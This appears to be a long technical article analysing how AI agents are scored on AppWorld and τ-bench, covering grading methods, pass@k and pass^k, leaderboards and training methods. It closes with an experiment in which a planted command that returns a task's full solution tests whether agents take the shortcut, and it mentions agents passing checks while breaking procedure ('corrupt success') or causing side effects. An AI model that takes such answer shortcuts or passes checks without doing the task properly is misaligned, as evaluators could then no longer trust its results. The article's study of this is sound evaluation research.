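An agent can also pass a final-state check with a lucky guess. If Nora asks whether she owes more to Priya or to Omar, an agent that answers without opening Splitwise will be right about half the time. Most AppWorld tasks are much harder to guess because they require specific details, such as a payment's recipient and amount.

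Comparing databases also can't show why an agent acted as it did. In Nora's original errand, the agent should pay her friends but not Lena, who is a colleague. One agent might leave Lena out because it checked the phone's contacts, and another because it stopped reading before it reached the page with her debt. The databases are identical in both cases, but the second agent will probably fail on another person's data.

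The check can also miss violations of procedural rules. τ-bench's shop policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before processing a return, but the database records the return the same way whether or not the agent does so. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful conversation, and later work calls a pass that violates procedure a "corrupt success."

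### Grading from the transcript

A grader that reads the transcript can detect many of these problems. The simplest method, action matching, checks whether every call in the reference solution appears in the agent's run. It is one of τ²-bench's five kinds of check. According to Inspect Evals, most tasks in the newer banking domain use a database comparison, while the rest check that the agent performed the required actions.

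Action matching rejects valid solutions that use different calls from the expected ones, as did the fixed lists of calls in early function-calling tests. It also needs an extra rule to catch unwanted actions, because a run can include harmful calls along with all the expected ones.

Another method is to write a statement about the conversation in ordinary language and have a language model judge whether it is true. Barres and colleagues give the example "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue." No database field records this, and an agent could express it in many ways, so neither a state check nor a string match would work well. Inspect Evals describes a grading model that judges goals like this for airline tasks, along with checks on tool calls and what the agent tells the customer.

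However, the judge can be wrong, and it may be wrong most often about collateral damage. Abrich cites AgentHorizon, a test of how well language models judge long runs on a computer. GPT-5.5 was the best model at recognising harmful side effects, but it identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of the 232 runs that had them. Comparing database tables would find many of these side effects without any judgement. The judge also has access to an agent's reasons only if the agent writes them down, and even then the written reasons may not be what caused its actions.

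A benchmark can also combine transcript checks with state checks. Chen and colleagues keep AppWorld's assertions and add a check that the agent asked its supervisor the necessary questions. The simulated supervisor has to match each message to a prepared question, so a program can check that no necessary question is missing.

### Scores for tasks and scenarios

AppWorld's main score, task goal completion (TGC), is the percentage of tasks in which every assertion holds. A stricter score, scenario goal completion (SGC), is the percentage of scenarios in which every task passes. If an agent passes all three tasks in one scenario and two of three in another, its TGC is 5/6, or 83.3%, and its SGC is 1/2, or 50%.

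How far SGC falls below TGC depends on how the failures are distributed. The trained model in *Explore More, Drift Less* scored 86.9% for TGC and 80.4% for SGC on test-normal, which works out at 146 of 168 tasks and 45 of 56 scenarios. If every task had an independent 86.9% chance of passing, the chance of passing all three in a scenario would be:

0.869 × 0.869 × 0.869 ≈ 0.656

SGC would then be about 65.6%, or 37 scenarios. The model passed eight more than that because its 22 failed tasks came from only 11 scenarios. SGC would have been 60.7% if each failed task had come from a different scenario, and 85.7% if they had come from as few scenarios as possible.

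We would expect clustering if some scenarios are harder than others. Suppose each task in a scenario passes independently with the same probability p. The expected SGC is then the average of p³ across scenarios, which is higher than the cube of the average p unless every scenario is equally hard. For a given TGC, an agent that does well on most scenarios but badly on a few will therefore have a higher SGC than one that makes occasional mistakes in all of them.

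SGC can therefore separate agents with similar TGC scores. Princeton HAL's *AppWorld Challenge* leaderboard lists two early GPT-4o agents that scored 19.7% and 19.2% for TGC on test-challenge. Their SGC scores were 7.9% and 12.2%, or 11 and 17 of the 139 scenarios. The agent with the slightly lower TGC score was more consistent across versions of the same problem, although a difference of six scenarios could partly be luck.

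### Scores for repeated attempts

SGC compares different versions of a task, usually with one attempt at each. pass@k and pass^k instead measure repeated attempts at the same task. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

To estimate them, researchers run each task n times, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. Yao and colleagues give these formulas for a single task:

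pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and it is zero if k is larger than n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four attempts (n = 4, c = 3), and we want pass@k and pass^k for k = 2. The four attempts form six possible pairs. Only one attempt failed, so every pair contains at least one success, and pass@2 is 1 − 0/6 = 1. Three of the six pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 3/6 = 0.5.

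The formula uses different attempts, so the same successful attempt can't count twice. Squaring the success rate of 0.75, which gives 0.5625, allows this double counting and on average makes the agent look more reliable than it is. When k is 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate, c/n.

pass@k answers the question of whether an agent can find a solution if it has several tries. This is useful to know when something can pick out the successful attempt, such as a set of tests for a computer program. It is also useful in training, because a model can learn from a rare success. It is less useful to Nora, who can't restore her bank balance after each failed attempt.

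pass^k answers the question of whether someone can rely on the agent every time, which matters more for customer service. In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o had a success rate of about 61% on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The higher figure means that it passed some tasks almost every time and others rarely, much as AppWorld's scenarios differ in difficulty.

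The choice of k can change which model scores higher. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, trained two versions of one model and tested them on a modified AppWorld. The version trained on AppWorld tasks did better on a single attempt, with a pass@1 of 44.2% against 34.5% for the version trained on more varied terminal tasks. But the second version was more likely to solve a task at least once in ten attempts, with a pass@10 of 69.0% against 65.8%.

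Pass^k can also vary widely when pass@k is high. Over four runs on test-normal, the model in *Explore More, Drift Less* averaged 83.2% and passed 93.5% of the tasks at least once. Its pass^4 could be anywhere from about 52% to 80%, depending on how the failures were spread over the tasks.

### Partial credit

Many researchers who train models on AppWorld use a softer score, the fraction of a task's checks that pass:

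passed checks / (passed checks + failed checks)

Partial credit is useful in training because the all-or-nothing result often gives a model nothing to learn from. A common training method has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score zero and none is reinforced. *Explore More, Drift Less* calculates the chance that a group of n attempts contains both a success and a failure as 1 − pⁿ − (1−p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. For a hard task with p = 0.05, this is 34% in a group of eight. With partial credit, the method can still reinforce a failed attempt that completed most of the task.

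*Explore More, Drift Less* instead increases the group to 32 attempts, which raises the chance to 81%. It keeps the all-or-nothing reward, arguing that partial credit can reinforce an attempt whose overall approach is wrong. The evidence for this is weak because switching to partial credit lowered the result by only 1.8 points, the smallest effect of any change the paper tested, and it trained only one model for each change.

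The fraction of checks passed may be useful in training, but it doesn't measure task completion. Suppose Nora's errand has five checks: that Omar was paid, that Priya was paid, that no other payments were made, that her contacts are unchanged, and that her emails are unchanged. An agent that pays Omar and Priya but also sends Lena $12 that Nora didn't ask to send passes four checks and scores 0.8. An agent that does nothing passes the last three and scores 0.6. An agent that fails one check in five on every task would average 80% across a benchmark without completing a single task.

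*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* avoids this problem by using the fraction only as a training reward and requiring every check to pass in reported results, as do Petrenko and colleagues. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) instead reports the fraction, averaged over four attempts, as "avg@4". On the Berkeley function-calling tasks in that paper, each attempt scores either 0 or 1, so "avg@4" is an ordinary success rate. On AppWorld, it includes credit for unfinished work, so readers can't compare it with another paper's TGC.

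## What the reported scores show

In the original *AppWorld* paper, Trivedi and colleagues reported that GPT-4o completed about 49% of the test-normal tasks and 30% of the test-challenge tasks. By June 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 82% and 81% with the same kind of simple agent. Much of this rise comes from better models, but researchers have also raised scores by changing the scaffold, allowing more turns, and training models on AppWorld itself.

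### AppWorld scores since 2024

To enter the official leaderboard, a team runs its agent on both test sets and submits the outputs for automatic scoring. StonyBrookNLP's *AppWorld Leaderboard* (2024) has teams encrypt their outputs to reduce the risk that they end up in the training data of future models. The scoring process doesn't rerun the agent, so other researchers depend on the team's own description for details such as how many attempts the agent had.

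Some early improvements came without a better model. In 2025, an agent that chose worked examples to suit each task raised GPT-4o to 68.5% on test-normal and 38.9% on test-challenge. The same year, LOOP, a version of the open model Qwen2.5-32B trained on AppWorld, reached 72.6% and 47.2%. CUGA, a system of several cooperating agents built on GPT-4.1, reached 73.2% and 57.6%. In February 2026, Qwen3-14B, a smaller model trained with the CANOPY method from *Explore More, Drift Less*, took first place with 86.9% and 67.6%.

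The leaderboard is a poor guide to recent commercial models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld*, which breaks the submissions down task by task, covered only eight models in July 2026, and the newest commercial one was GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Its pass rates also need some care, because the 27% it gives for the first version of GPT-4o works out as the average of four different agents over both test sets. The best of the four passed 36%.

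Scores for newer models come mainly from research papers that use AppWorld to test something else. *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares seven models with and without ASSAY, a system that adds written advice to the prompt. No scores seem to be available for the flagship models released in autumn 2026.

The table gives task goal completion in percent, for agents that worked on tasks separately, with one attempt each. ReAct is a simple agent that alternates between writing some brief reasoning and taking an action.

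| Agent | Model | Did the researchers train the model on AppWorld? | Test-normal | Test-challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (2024) | GPT-4o | No | 48.8 | 30.2 |
| LOOP | Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | 72.6 | 47.2 |
| CUGA | GPT-4.1 | No | 73.2 | 57.6 |
| CANOPY | Qwen3-14B | Yes | 86.9 | 67.6 |
| ReAct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 83.9 | 70.3 |
| ASSAY | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 89.3 | 75.3 |
| ReAct | GPT-5.4 | No | 82.1 | 81.1 |
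| ASSAY | GPT-5.4 | No | 88.7 | 85.4 |

Even the runs in these rows had somewhat different setups. Wang and colleagues allowed 40 steps and used the models without extended reasoning, while the CANOPY run allowed up to 100 turns.

Petrenko and colleagues also trained a model that reached 79% on test-normal and 71% on test-challenge. Its test-challenge score is higher than CANOPY's, although *Explore More, Drift Less* leaves this model out of its comparison. Fixing numerical errors in the training software was enough to produce these scores. The software had rounded the model's output probabilities too coarsely, which made it harder for training to reinforce good actions that the model rarely took.

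### Scores that are not comparable

IBM's HCL-GP system, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, has the highest published scores, with 98.2% on test-normal and 98.3% on test-challenge. *Learning and Reusing Policy Decompositions for Hierarchical Generalized Planning with LLM Agents* (Sohrabi, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system writes general programs with parameters, saves useful parts of the successful ones, and builds later programs from those parts.

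*Explore More, Drift Less* lists these scores but marks them as not comparable with the others, because HCL-GP works on a scenario's tasks jointly and debugs its programs during the test. An ordinary agent starts each task knowing nothing about the other two, so in the shirt scenario it would have to find out three separate times how Amazon handles sizes. A system that takes the three tasks together has to find this out only once, and if it can correct a program that didn't work, it effectively gets extra attempts.

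The scenario scores are what we would expect if one program serves all the tasks in a scenario. HCL-GP's scenario score on test-normal is also 98.2%, so it failed three of the 168 tasks, all from the same scenario. On test-challenge, its seven failures came from three scenarios. The result suggests that a current model, given enough support, can write working programs for almost every scenario. It doesn't measure how many tasks Sonnet 4.6 would complete as an ordinary agent.

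Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed 85.3% of the original AppWorld tasks and 70.6% of the scenarios, before they modified the tasks to require questions to the supervisor. These scores appear to cover only the 34 of 139 test-challenge scenarios they used to build their variant, since the percentages match 87 of 102 tasks and 24 of 34 scenarios. Those 34 scenarios may be easier or harder than the rest.

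Papers also introduce errors when they copy scores from each other. *Explore More, Drift Less* gives Sonnet 4.5's scenario scores on test-normal as 70.3% with ReAct and 75.3% with ASSAY. Wang and colleagues report these numbers as task scores on test-challenge. Test-normal has 56 scenarios, and no whole number out of 56 gives either percentage, so neither could be a scenario score on that split.

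Models can differ in how many tasks they were trained on. *When Should Agents Think* (2026) trains on both the training and development tasks, 147 in total, while CANOPY trains on 90.

### One model, several scaffolds

*AppWorld Normal*, Princeton HAL's leaderboard for the easier test set, lists four agents that used the same version of GPT-4o. Their scores range from 32.1% to 48.8%, and their costs for the 168 tasks range from about $20 to $225. The most expensive agent came second, with 44.6%, while the highest-scoring one cost $122.

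Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more recent example, completed 83.9% of test-normal tasks as a plain ReAct agent and 89.3% with ASSAY, a difference of nine tasks. On test-challenge, it completed 21 more of the 417 tasks with ASSAY than without it.

ASSAY starts with a library of roughly 70 to 130 "skills", short pieces of advice that a language model wrote after runs on the training tasks. One is to check that the names in a note match contacts before sending Venmo requests. The check helps with shared expenses but wastes steps on single-app tasks.

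To find out which skills help on which tasks, Wang and colleagues ran each model on 15 development tasks 12 times, including each skill in a run with 40% probability. They estimated a skill's effect on a task as the success rate with the skill minus the success rate without it. For each test task, ASSAY finds the eight most similar development tasks and removes the skills that seem to hurt performance on them.

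Without this selection, advice can make an agent worse. ACE, an earlier system that supplies its whole library every time, lowered GPT-5.1's score on test-challenge from 52.5% to 49.9%, whereas ASSAY raised it to 66.4%. In one task, the agent had to buy a coffee grinder that would fit on a small countertop. It failed with the full library, which included a rule about checking Spotify playback, but succeeded after ASSAY removed that rule and one other.

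Part of ASSAY's gain comes from five instructions that the researchers wrote by hand, on things like reading every page of results and identifying the same person in different apps. With GPT-5.1 on test-normal, these account for about 6 of the 15.5 points that ASSAY adds. The instructions draw on AppWorld's documentation and on failures in its training tasks, so they give the agent knowledge of this benchmark.

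Scores rose for all seven models on both test sets, which is fairly good evidence that ASSAY works. The evidence about individual skills is much weaker because each estimate compares about five runs with about seven. Chance alone could produce much of the paper's finding that over 90% of skills help on some tasks and hurt on others.

The ASSAY scaffold added 22.6 points to GPT-4o's score on test-normal but only 6.6 to GPT-5.4's and 5.4 to Sonnet 4.5's, mostly because the newer models had fewer failures left to fix. The share of failures it eliminated declined much less, from 44% for GPT-4o to 37% for GPT-5.4 and 33% for Sonnet 4.5, so the point gains alone exaggerate how much less the scaffold helped the newer models.

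### Training a small model with CANOPY

CANOPY kept the scaffold simple and instead trained the model, Qwen3-14B, for 90 rounds on the 90 training tasks. In each round, the model attempted every task 32 times, AppWorld's checks marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, and the researchers updated the model once. The 259,200 attempts took 42 hours on 64 GPUs. The training used no example solutions from people or stronger models.

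The groups are this large because a group is useful for training only if it contains both a success and a failure. If each attempt at a hard task has a probability p = 0.05 of passing, about 34% of groups of eight are useful, compared with 81% of groups of 32. The expected share of useful groups is 1 − pⁿ − (1−p)ⁿ, where pⁿ is the chance that all n attempts pass and (1−p)ⁿ is the chance that all n fail. The percentages are the same for a task that the model passes 95% of the time.

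Larger groups also make training depend less on a single lucky success. When only one attempt in a group passes, it gets n−1 times as much weight in the update as each failure. For p = 0.05, about 83% of the useful groups of eight have only one success, compared with about 40% of the useful groups of 32.

During training, groups with no successes disappeared within about ten rounds. Later, most groups passed completely, and the hardest tasks were the last ones that still provided anything to learn from. This supports the decision to keep those tasks, which were left out of LOOP's training because they were considered harmful.

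The other half of the method limits how much the model changes during training, because repeated practice on the same 90 tasks can narrow its behaviour until it stops trying alternatives. CANOPY penalises the model for moving away from its original output probabilities. It also uses each batch of attempts for only one update, so the model always learns from its current behaviour.

#### Results and turn limits

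The researchers tested the original and trained models four times on each task. "Best of four" is the percentage of tasks that a model passed at least once.

| Model | Turn limit | Test-normal, mean | Test-normal, best of four | Test-challenge, mean | Test-challenge, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 32.4 | 58.9 | 19.7 | 37.7 |
| Trained | 50 | 79.5 | 89.2 | 54.6 | 67.7 |
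| Trained | 100 | 83.2 | 93.5 | 66.1 | 82.5 |

With the same limit of 100 turns, training raised the mean score on test-normal from 32.4% to 83.2%. Raising the turn limit had a much smaller effect, increasing the original model's score from 22.8% to 32.4% and the trained model's from 79.5% to 83.2%. The effect was larger on test-challenge, where the trained model gained 11.5 points. Some of the gains from the higher limit may be due to those runs' lower sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices less random.

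The 86.9% on the leaderboard came from a single run with the larger budget. Four runs averaged 83.2%, which is a better estimate of how the model usually performs.

On test-challenge, the gap between 66.1% and 82.5% shows that the model completes many tasks only some of the time. The share of tasks it completed all four times could be anywhere from 17% to 61%.

*Explore More, Drift Less* argues that training gave the model abilities that repeated sampling from the original can't reach, because the single run's 86.9% is far above the original model's best-of-four score of 58.9%. But four attempts are not many, and groups with no success disappeared early, which suggests that the model could already complete even the hardest training tasks occasionally after very little training.

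#### What the ablations show

In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a method to see how much that part matters. For each variant, the CANOPY researchers trained a new model from the start and tested it on test-normal with the 50-turn limit.

| Variant | Mean score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.5 | |
| Partial credit for failed attempts | 77.7 | −1.8 |
| Less weight on each token of a long attempt | 74.1 | −5.4 |
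| Hardest tasks left out | 73.5 | −6.0 |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | 72.5 | −7.0 |
| Groups of 8 attempts instead of 32 | 63.1 | −16.4 |
| Two updates per batch instead of one | 62.1 | −17.4 |

The two largest effects are hard to interpret. The variant with groups of eight had only a quarter as many attempts in total, so its lower score may reflect less practice rather than smaller groups. Splitting each batch into two updates doubled the number of updates but also halved the data behind each one. *Explore More, Drift Less* acknowledges both problems and notes that only one model was trained per variant.

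Even the worst variant scored 39 points above the original model with the same turn limit. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from ordinary reinforcement learning on AppWorld tasks, with a smaller contribution from the refinements.

Similar runs had stalled at about 47% because faults in the researchers' AppWorld server silently corrupted some attempts. After the researchers stabilised the server, comparable training methods reached 73% to 74%.

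### General skill or practice in one world

CANOPY's model may have learned a general skill for working with unfamiliar software. Test-challenge includes apps that never appear in training, so the model can't have memorised their operations, but it still improved by 46 points on test-challenge, almost as much as the 51 points on test-normal.

The trained model scored 17 points lower on test-challenge than on test-normal, but this is weak evidence of narrow learning. Wang and colleagues tested plain ReAct agents using models they hadn't trained on AppWorld, and the gap was 14 points for Sonnet 4.5, 22 for DeepSeek-V3 and 23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1 for GPT-5.4. Test-challenge also has a larger share of tasks at the highest difficulty level (47%, compared with 37%), so unfamiliar apps are only one possible reason for the gap.

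On the other hand, the unfamiliar apps share AppWorld's conventions. The agent looks up their operations in the same documentation app, gets passwords from the same supervisor app, and reports completion with the same call. The model had 2,880 attempts at each training task to learn these conventions, and by the end it passed over 99% of its training attempts. If it has learned that "friends" means people in the phone's contacts, this will help with many AppWorld tasks but perhaps not outside AppWorld.

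A good test would be to run the trained model, without further training, in a simulated world with different conventions. *Explore More, Drift Less* doesn't include this test. It does report a gain from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, but for a different model, Qwen3.5-9B, trained on 5,639 repair tasks. This shows that the training approach works in a second domain, but not whether the model trained on AppWorld can do anything outside it.

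Both explanations are probably partly right. The results on test-challenge rule out simple memorisation of apps, but they can't distinguish a general skill from familiarity with AppWorld's conventions. The same question applies to LOOP and any other model with similarly narrow training.

### How much room is left

Test-normal no longer separates the leading agents well. CANOPY passed 146 of the 168 test-normal tasks, ASSAY with GPT-5.4 passed 149, and ASSAY with Sonnet 4.5 passed 150. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Test-challenge still separates the same agents. CANOPY scored 67.6%, ASSAY with GPT-5.4 scored 85.4%, and ASSAY with Sonnet 4.5 scored 75.3%. Scenario scores leave more room for improvement than task scores, since CANOPY completed only 50.4% of the test-challenge scenarios.

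Small models have more room to improve, and researchers still use AppWorld to compare ways of training them. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, from November 2026, brought Qwen3.5-4B to 45.6% on test-normal and 27.0% on test-challenge. It trained eight copies of the model in parallel and replaced the weights and settings of weaker copies with those of stronger ones. On average, these copies did better than eight that trained separately for the same time.

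AppWorld doesn't seem to have a human baseline. Princeton HAL lists only language models, as do the comparison tables in the papers on CANOPY and ASSAY. AppWorld's solution programs show that 100% is possible, but the people who wrote them knew what the checks required, while a person taking the test would have only the instruction and the documentation. It is therefore unclear whether a careful person would score above or below 89%, and how many of the remaining failures come from unclear instructions.

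The top scores in the τ-bench family have a similar problem. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks. In a later version of the public leaderboard, which Wang and colleagues reproduce in part, the top five models are all Claude models, with scores from 80.5% to 86.2%. With 115 tasks, each score has a standard error between 3 and 4 points, so the order of those five means little. The shop tasks still separate them from weaker models, such as o4-mini, which scored 71.8%.

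Scores on the shop tasks also depend on the settings. In Wang and colleagues' own runs, which did not use extended reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 62.6%, below the older GPT-4.1 at 68.0%. ASSAY raised GPT-5.4's score from 73.9% to 80.9% but made no difference to GPT-5.1's or Sonnet 4.5's.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 95.8% on the telecom tasks on the official leaderboard, so a newer model can beat it by at most 4.2 points, or about five of the 114 tasks. The banking tasks may distinguish better between leading models because the agent also has to search the bank's documents.

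## Experiments on how agents use documentation

Agents in AppWorld also have to search documentation, deciding what to look up in the `api_docs` app and when to stop. Researchers have trained a model in AppWorld and counted its lookups, put a task's full solution where agents would see it, and shortened or rewritten the descriptions that other agents depend on.

### From a list of apps to a single call

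Transcripts in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) show how an agent works through the documentation. It can begin by calling `show_app_descriptions`, which returns each app's name and a one-line description. For Nora's debts, it would pick out Splitwise, Venmo and the phone. It then passes an app's name to `show_api_descriptions`, which lists that app's operations with a one-line description of each. Finally, it passes an operation's name to `show_api_doc`, which returns the full entry, with the type and meaning of every argument and the format of the response.

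The last step gives the agent details it would otherwise have to guess, such as whether Venmo identifies a recipient by email address or by user number. A model can make plausible guesses because AppWorld imitates services that its training data probably describes. But even real interfaces to the same service can differ. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Todoist's API reference with two tools that connect agents to Todoist, and found that the highest task priority is 1 in some places and 4 in others.

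Looking up documentation in stages also saves context space. *TabAgent* (Levy, Shlomov and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,470 arguments across AppWorld's 457 operations. In the paper's agent, each call to GPT-5.4 to pick suitable tools takes about 21,000 tokens, and the agent chooses from one app's catalogue at a time. Full entries for all the apps could therefore exceed 100,000 tokens. Current models can accept a prompt that long, but the agent would carry it through dozens of turns and use very little of it, since a task needs on average only 8.2 different operations in test-normal and 10.5 in test-challenge.

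Those tasks take 42.5 and 46.8 calls on average, far more than the number of different operations, because an agent repeats the same operation for each page or person. The 9.8 API calls per task that *ProST* gives therefore seems to be a count of different operations, and the real number of calls is several times higher.

### Full lists, shortlists and reference lists

A benchmark or scaffold can spare the agent some or all of this search. Doing so changes which skills the score measures.

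| What the agent receives | What it still has to do | What it no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A documentation app | Find the operation, read its entry and call it correctly | |
| Every description at the start | Choose from the list and call correctly | Search, and decide when to read |
| A shortlist from another model | Call correctly, and cope if a tool is missing | Most of the choosing |
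| The reference solution's list | Work out the arguments and the order | All of the choosing, and some of the planning |

τ-bench's shop gives the agent all 15 tools at the start, which is reasonable for so small a set. It tests whether the agent can choose well and follow the policy, but an agent that never reads documentation on its own initiative loses nothing there.

The reference solution's list can reveal how to interpret a task as well as which operations to use. If the list for Nora's errand includes the operation that searches the phone's contacts, the agent has a strong hint that "friends" means those contacts. It no longer has to work out that a third app is involved, which is one of the harder parts of the task. Researchers could also build such lists for only some tasks, because AppWorld's public solutions don't cover the test sets.

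A shortlist falls between these extremes. The function-calling agent that Chen and colleagues tested builds its own shortlist by reading short descriptions and listing every operation it might need. CUGA, the system of cooperating agents from the leaderboard, has a separate component that asks a language model for a shortlist. Levy and colleagues replaced that component with a small classifier, trained on successful CUGA runs, that scores each tool for the task. The classifier takes about 3 milliseconds per decision, compared with 7.5 seconds for GPT-5.4.

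Across five apps, the classifier's nine highest-ranked tools included 92% to 100% of the tools that a successful run had used. A standard keyword search, which matched the task description against the tool documentation, found only 54% to 74% of them, so matching words is a poor way to find AppWorld tools.

The 92% to 100% is less impressive than it sounds because the classifier gets nine guesses per record, and each record covers a single app and contains only 2.6 tools on average. SimpleNote has only 17 tools, so nine picked at random would include about half of the right ones. When the shortlist was limited to the number of tools actually used, the classifier recovered 96% for SimpleNote but 66% for Gmail and 61% for Spotify. The correct answers also come only from runs that CUGA completed, so they leave out any task where CUGA fails because it can't find the right tool.

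Levy and colleagues then put the classifier into a running agent on 24 tasks. The agent passed 27.1% of them, compared with 29.2% when GPT-5.4 made the shortlist. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 18.8 points worse to 16.7 points better, so the test can't rule out a large effect in either direction. Most runs failed in both versions, and 82% of the classifier version's failures also occurred with GPT-5.4's shortlist. GPT-5.4 passed more than 80% of the tasks in both test sets when it worked as a plain ReAct agent and read the documentation itself. The 24 tasks may be harder than average, but a scaffold that fails this often for other reasons is poorly suited to measuring the effect of a shortlist.

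### Documentation lookups after LOOP training

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* examined how training with LOOP, a reinforcement-learning method that CANOPY has since outscored, changed the model's behaviour.

The name stands for a "leave-one-out" version of proximal policy optimization, a standard training method that limits how far each update can move the model. The model attempts a task several times, and AppWorld's checks score each attempt. To decide how strongly to reinforce an attempt, LOOP compares its score with the average of the others:

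advantage of attempt i = Rᵢ − (sum of the other scores) / (K − 1)

Here Rᵢ is the attempt's score and K is the number of attempts. If one of four attempts passes, its advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, while each failure gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. LOOP uses only the scores, while many other methods train a second network to predict how well an attempt should go. The trained 32-billion-parameter model beat an agent built on OpenAI's much larger o1 by nine points.

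This reward has no term for documentation use, but the model's documentation lookups on the development tasks rose from 3.0 to 4.7 per run. Uses of words beginning with "assum-", as in "I'll assume that", fell from 0.68 to 0.024 per run. Uses of "dummy", which tends to mark a value the model made up to fill a gap, fell from 0.18 to 0.029 per run.

These changes make sense together. An agent that reads the documentation for a login operation learns that it needs a password and can fetch it, while an agent that doesn't may invent a password and fail. Attempts in which the agent reads the documentation pass more often, so training reinforces the reading along with everything else the agent did in those attempts.

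On the training tasks, "assum-" words fell only from 1.94 to 1.54, so their near-disappearance on the development tasks may not be typical. Word counts are also an indirect measure, because a model can make assumptions without using those words. Lookups and scores rose during the same training, but that doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the lookups. Researchers could test this by limiting how many entries the trained model may read and measuring how far its score falls.

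### A command that returns the solution

Reading a documentation entry helps little if the agent doesn't act on it. Engländer and colleagues placed a complete solution in plain view in the environment and recorded whether agents used it.

For this experiment, the researchers turned AppWorld into a command-line program. An agent types `cli --help` to see the available apps, then asks for help on one of them, much as it would with the documentation app. The researchers added a command called `solution` to the list and described it as a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The prompt required every agent to run `cli --help` before starting, so almost every agent would see the new command. The test used AppWorld's development tasks, with ten attempts at each.

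The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome. The last two rows show average results over three training runs for versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers trained on different kinds of task.

| Model | Passed, original AppWorld | Passed, solution added | Saw the command | Called it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning | 3.2 | 4.2 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 28.8 | 29.6 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
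| gpt-oss-120b, high | 40.5 | 43.1 | 97.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | | 41.4 | 99.8 | 2.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 63.3 | 62.3 | 100.0 | 0.3 |
| Command A, terminal tasks | 34.7 | 34.5 | 90.8 | 6.3 |
| Command A, AppWorld tasks | 43.8 | 44.2 | 98.4 | 3.7 |

With reasoning set to high, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b saw the command in 97.54% of runs and called it in 0.53%. The percentages fit 57 tasks with ten attempts each, which would mean the model saw the command in 556 of 570 runs and called it in three. More than half of the runs failed, and in nearly all of those the agent had already seen a way to get the answer.

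This model's pass rate rose from 40.5% to 43.1%, probably with little contribution from the solution. Three runs can add at most half a point to the score, so the rest of the rise is likely ordinary variation between runs. GLM-4.7's score fell by a point.

In AppWorld, reasoning effort greatly affected how well gpt-oss-120b did the tasks but barely affected whether it called the command. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of general command-line tasks, the solution was in a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working directory. There, by contrast, the model opened or ran the file in 11% of runs with low reasoning effort and 37% with high, so more reasoning can help an agent use something it finds unexpectedly.

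The gap between the two benchmarks partly reflects their prompts. The Terminal-Bench prompt told agents to investigate every file they found, while the AppWorld prompt only told them to find out which APIs were available. Without any instruction to explore, gpt-oss-120b used the Terminal-Bench solution in 23% of runs. That is still far above the 0.5% on AppWorld, but some of the remaining difference may come from the form of the solution. A file in a nearly empty directory stands out more than an entry between `simple_note` and `splitwise` in an alphabetical list.

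### Ignoring a shortcut or declining it

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack "environmental curiosity", meaning they don't recognise and investigate useful information they weren't looking for. But an agent might notice the command and choose not to use it. A command that gives away the answer looks like a trap, a mistake by the test's designers, or a way of cheating, so a well-behaved agent could have good reason to avoid it. The prompt also told agents to do the task "all by yourself" and never to turn to the user for help. An agent could take "all by yourself" to rule out more than asking the user.

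The most direct evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning. The researchers used GLM-4.7 to sort the runs that didn't call the command into five groups, based on the three turns after each time the agent saw it.

| What the reasoning contained | gpt-oss-120b, AppWorld (%) | GLM-4.7, AppWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the solution | 78.3 | 99.6 |
| A mention, but no plan to use it | 21.0 | 0.2 |
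| Suspicion of a trap | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A stated preference for its own approach | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| A plan to use it that the agent didn't carry out | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For gpt-oss-120b, 0.7% is about four runs. The mentions in the second group can be very slight. In one example, the model copies out the whole list of apps, including "solution", and then starts looking for a way to find the supervisor's roommates. The researchers checked 50 of the judge's classifications by hand and found the supporting evidence correct in all of them.

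This is evidence against deliberate refusal, but only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects what the model does. A model trained to avoid shortcuts might ignore one without mentioning it, just as a person taking an exam might not consider reading someone else's paper.

Renaming the file can test whether the word "solution" deters agents from opening it. If it does, a neutral name should make them more willing to open the file. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37.1% of runs when the file was called `solution.sh` and 37.5% when it was called `README.md`. The pass rates were 55.9% and 51.7%, respectively. Agents often open READMEs routinely, so the new name might have been expected to increase use of the solution even if the original name deterred no agents.

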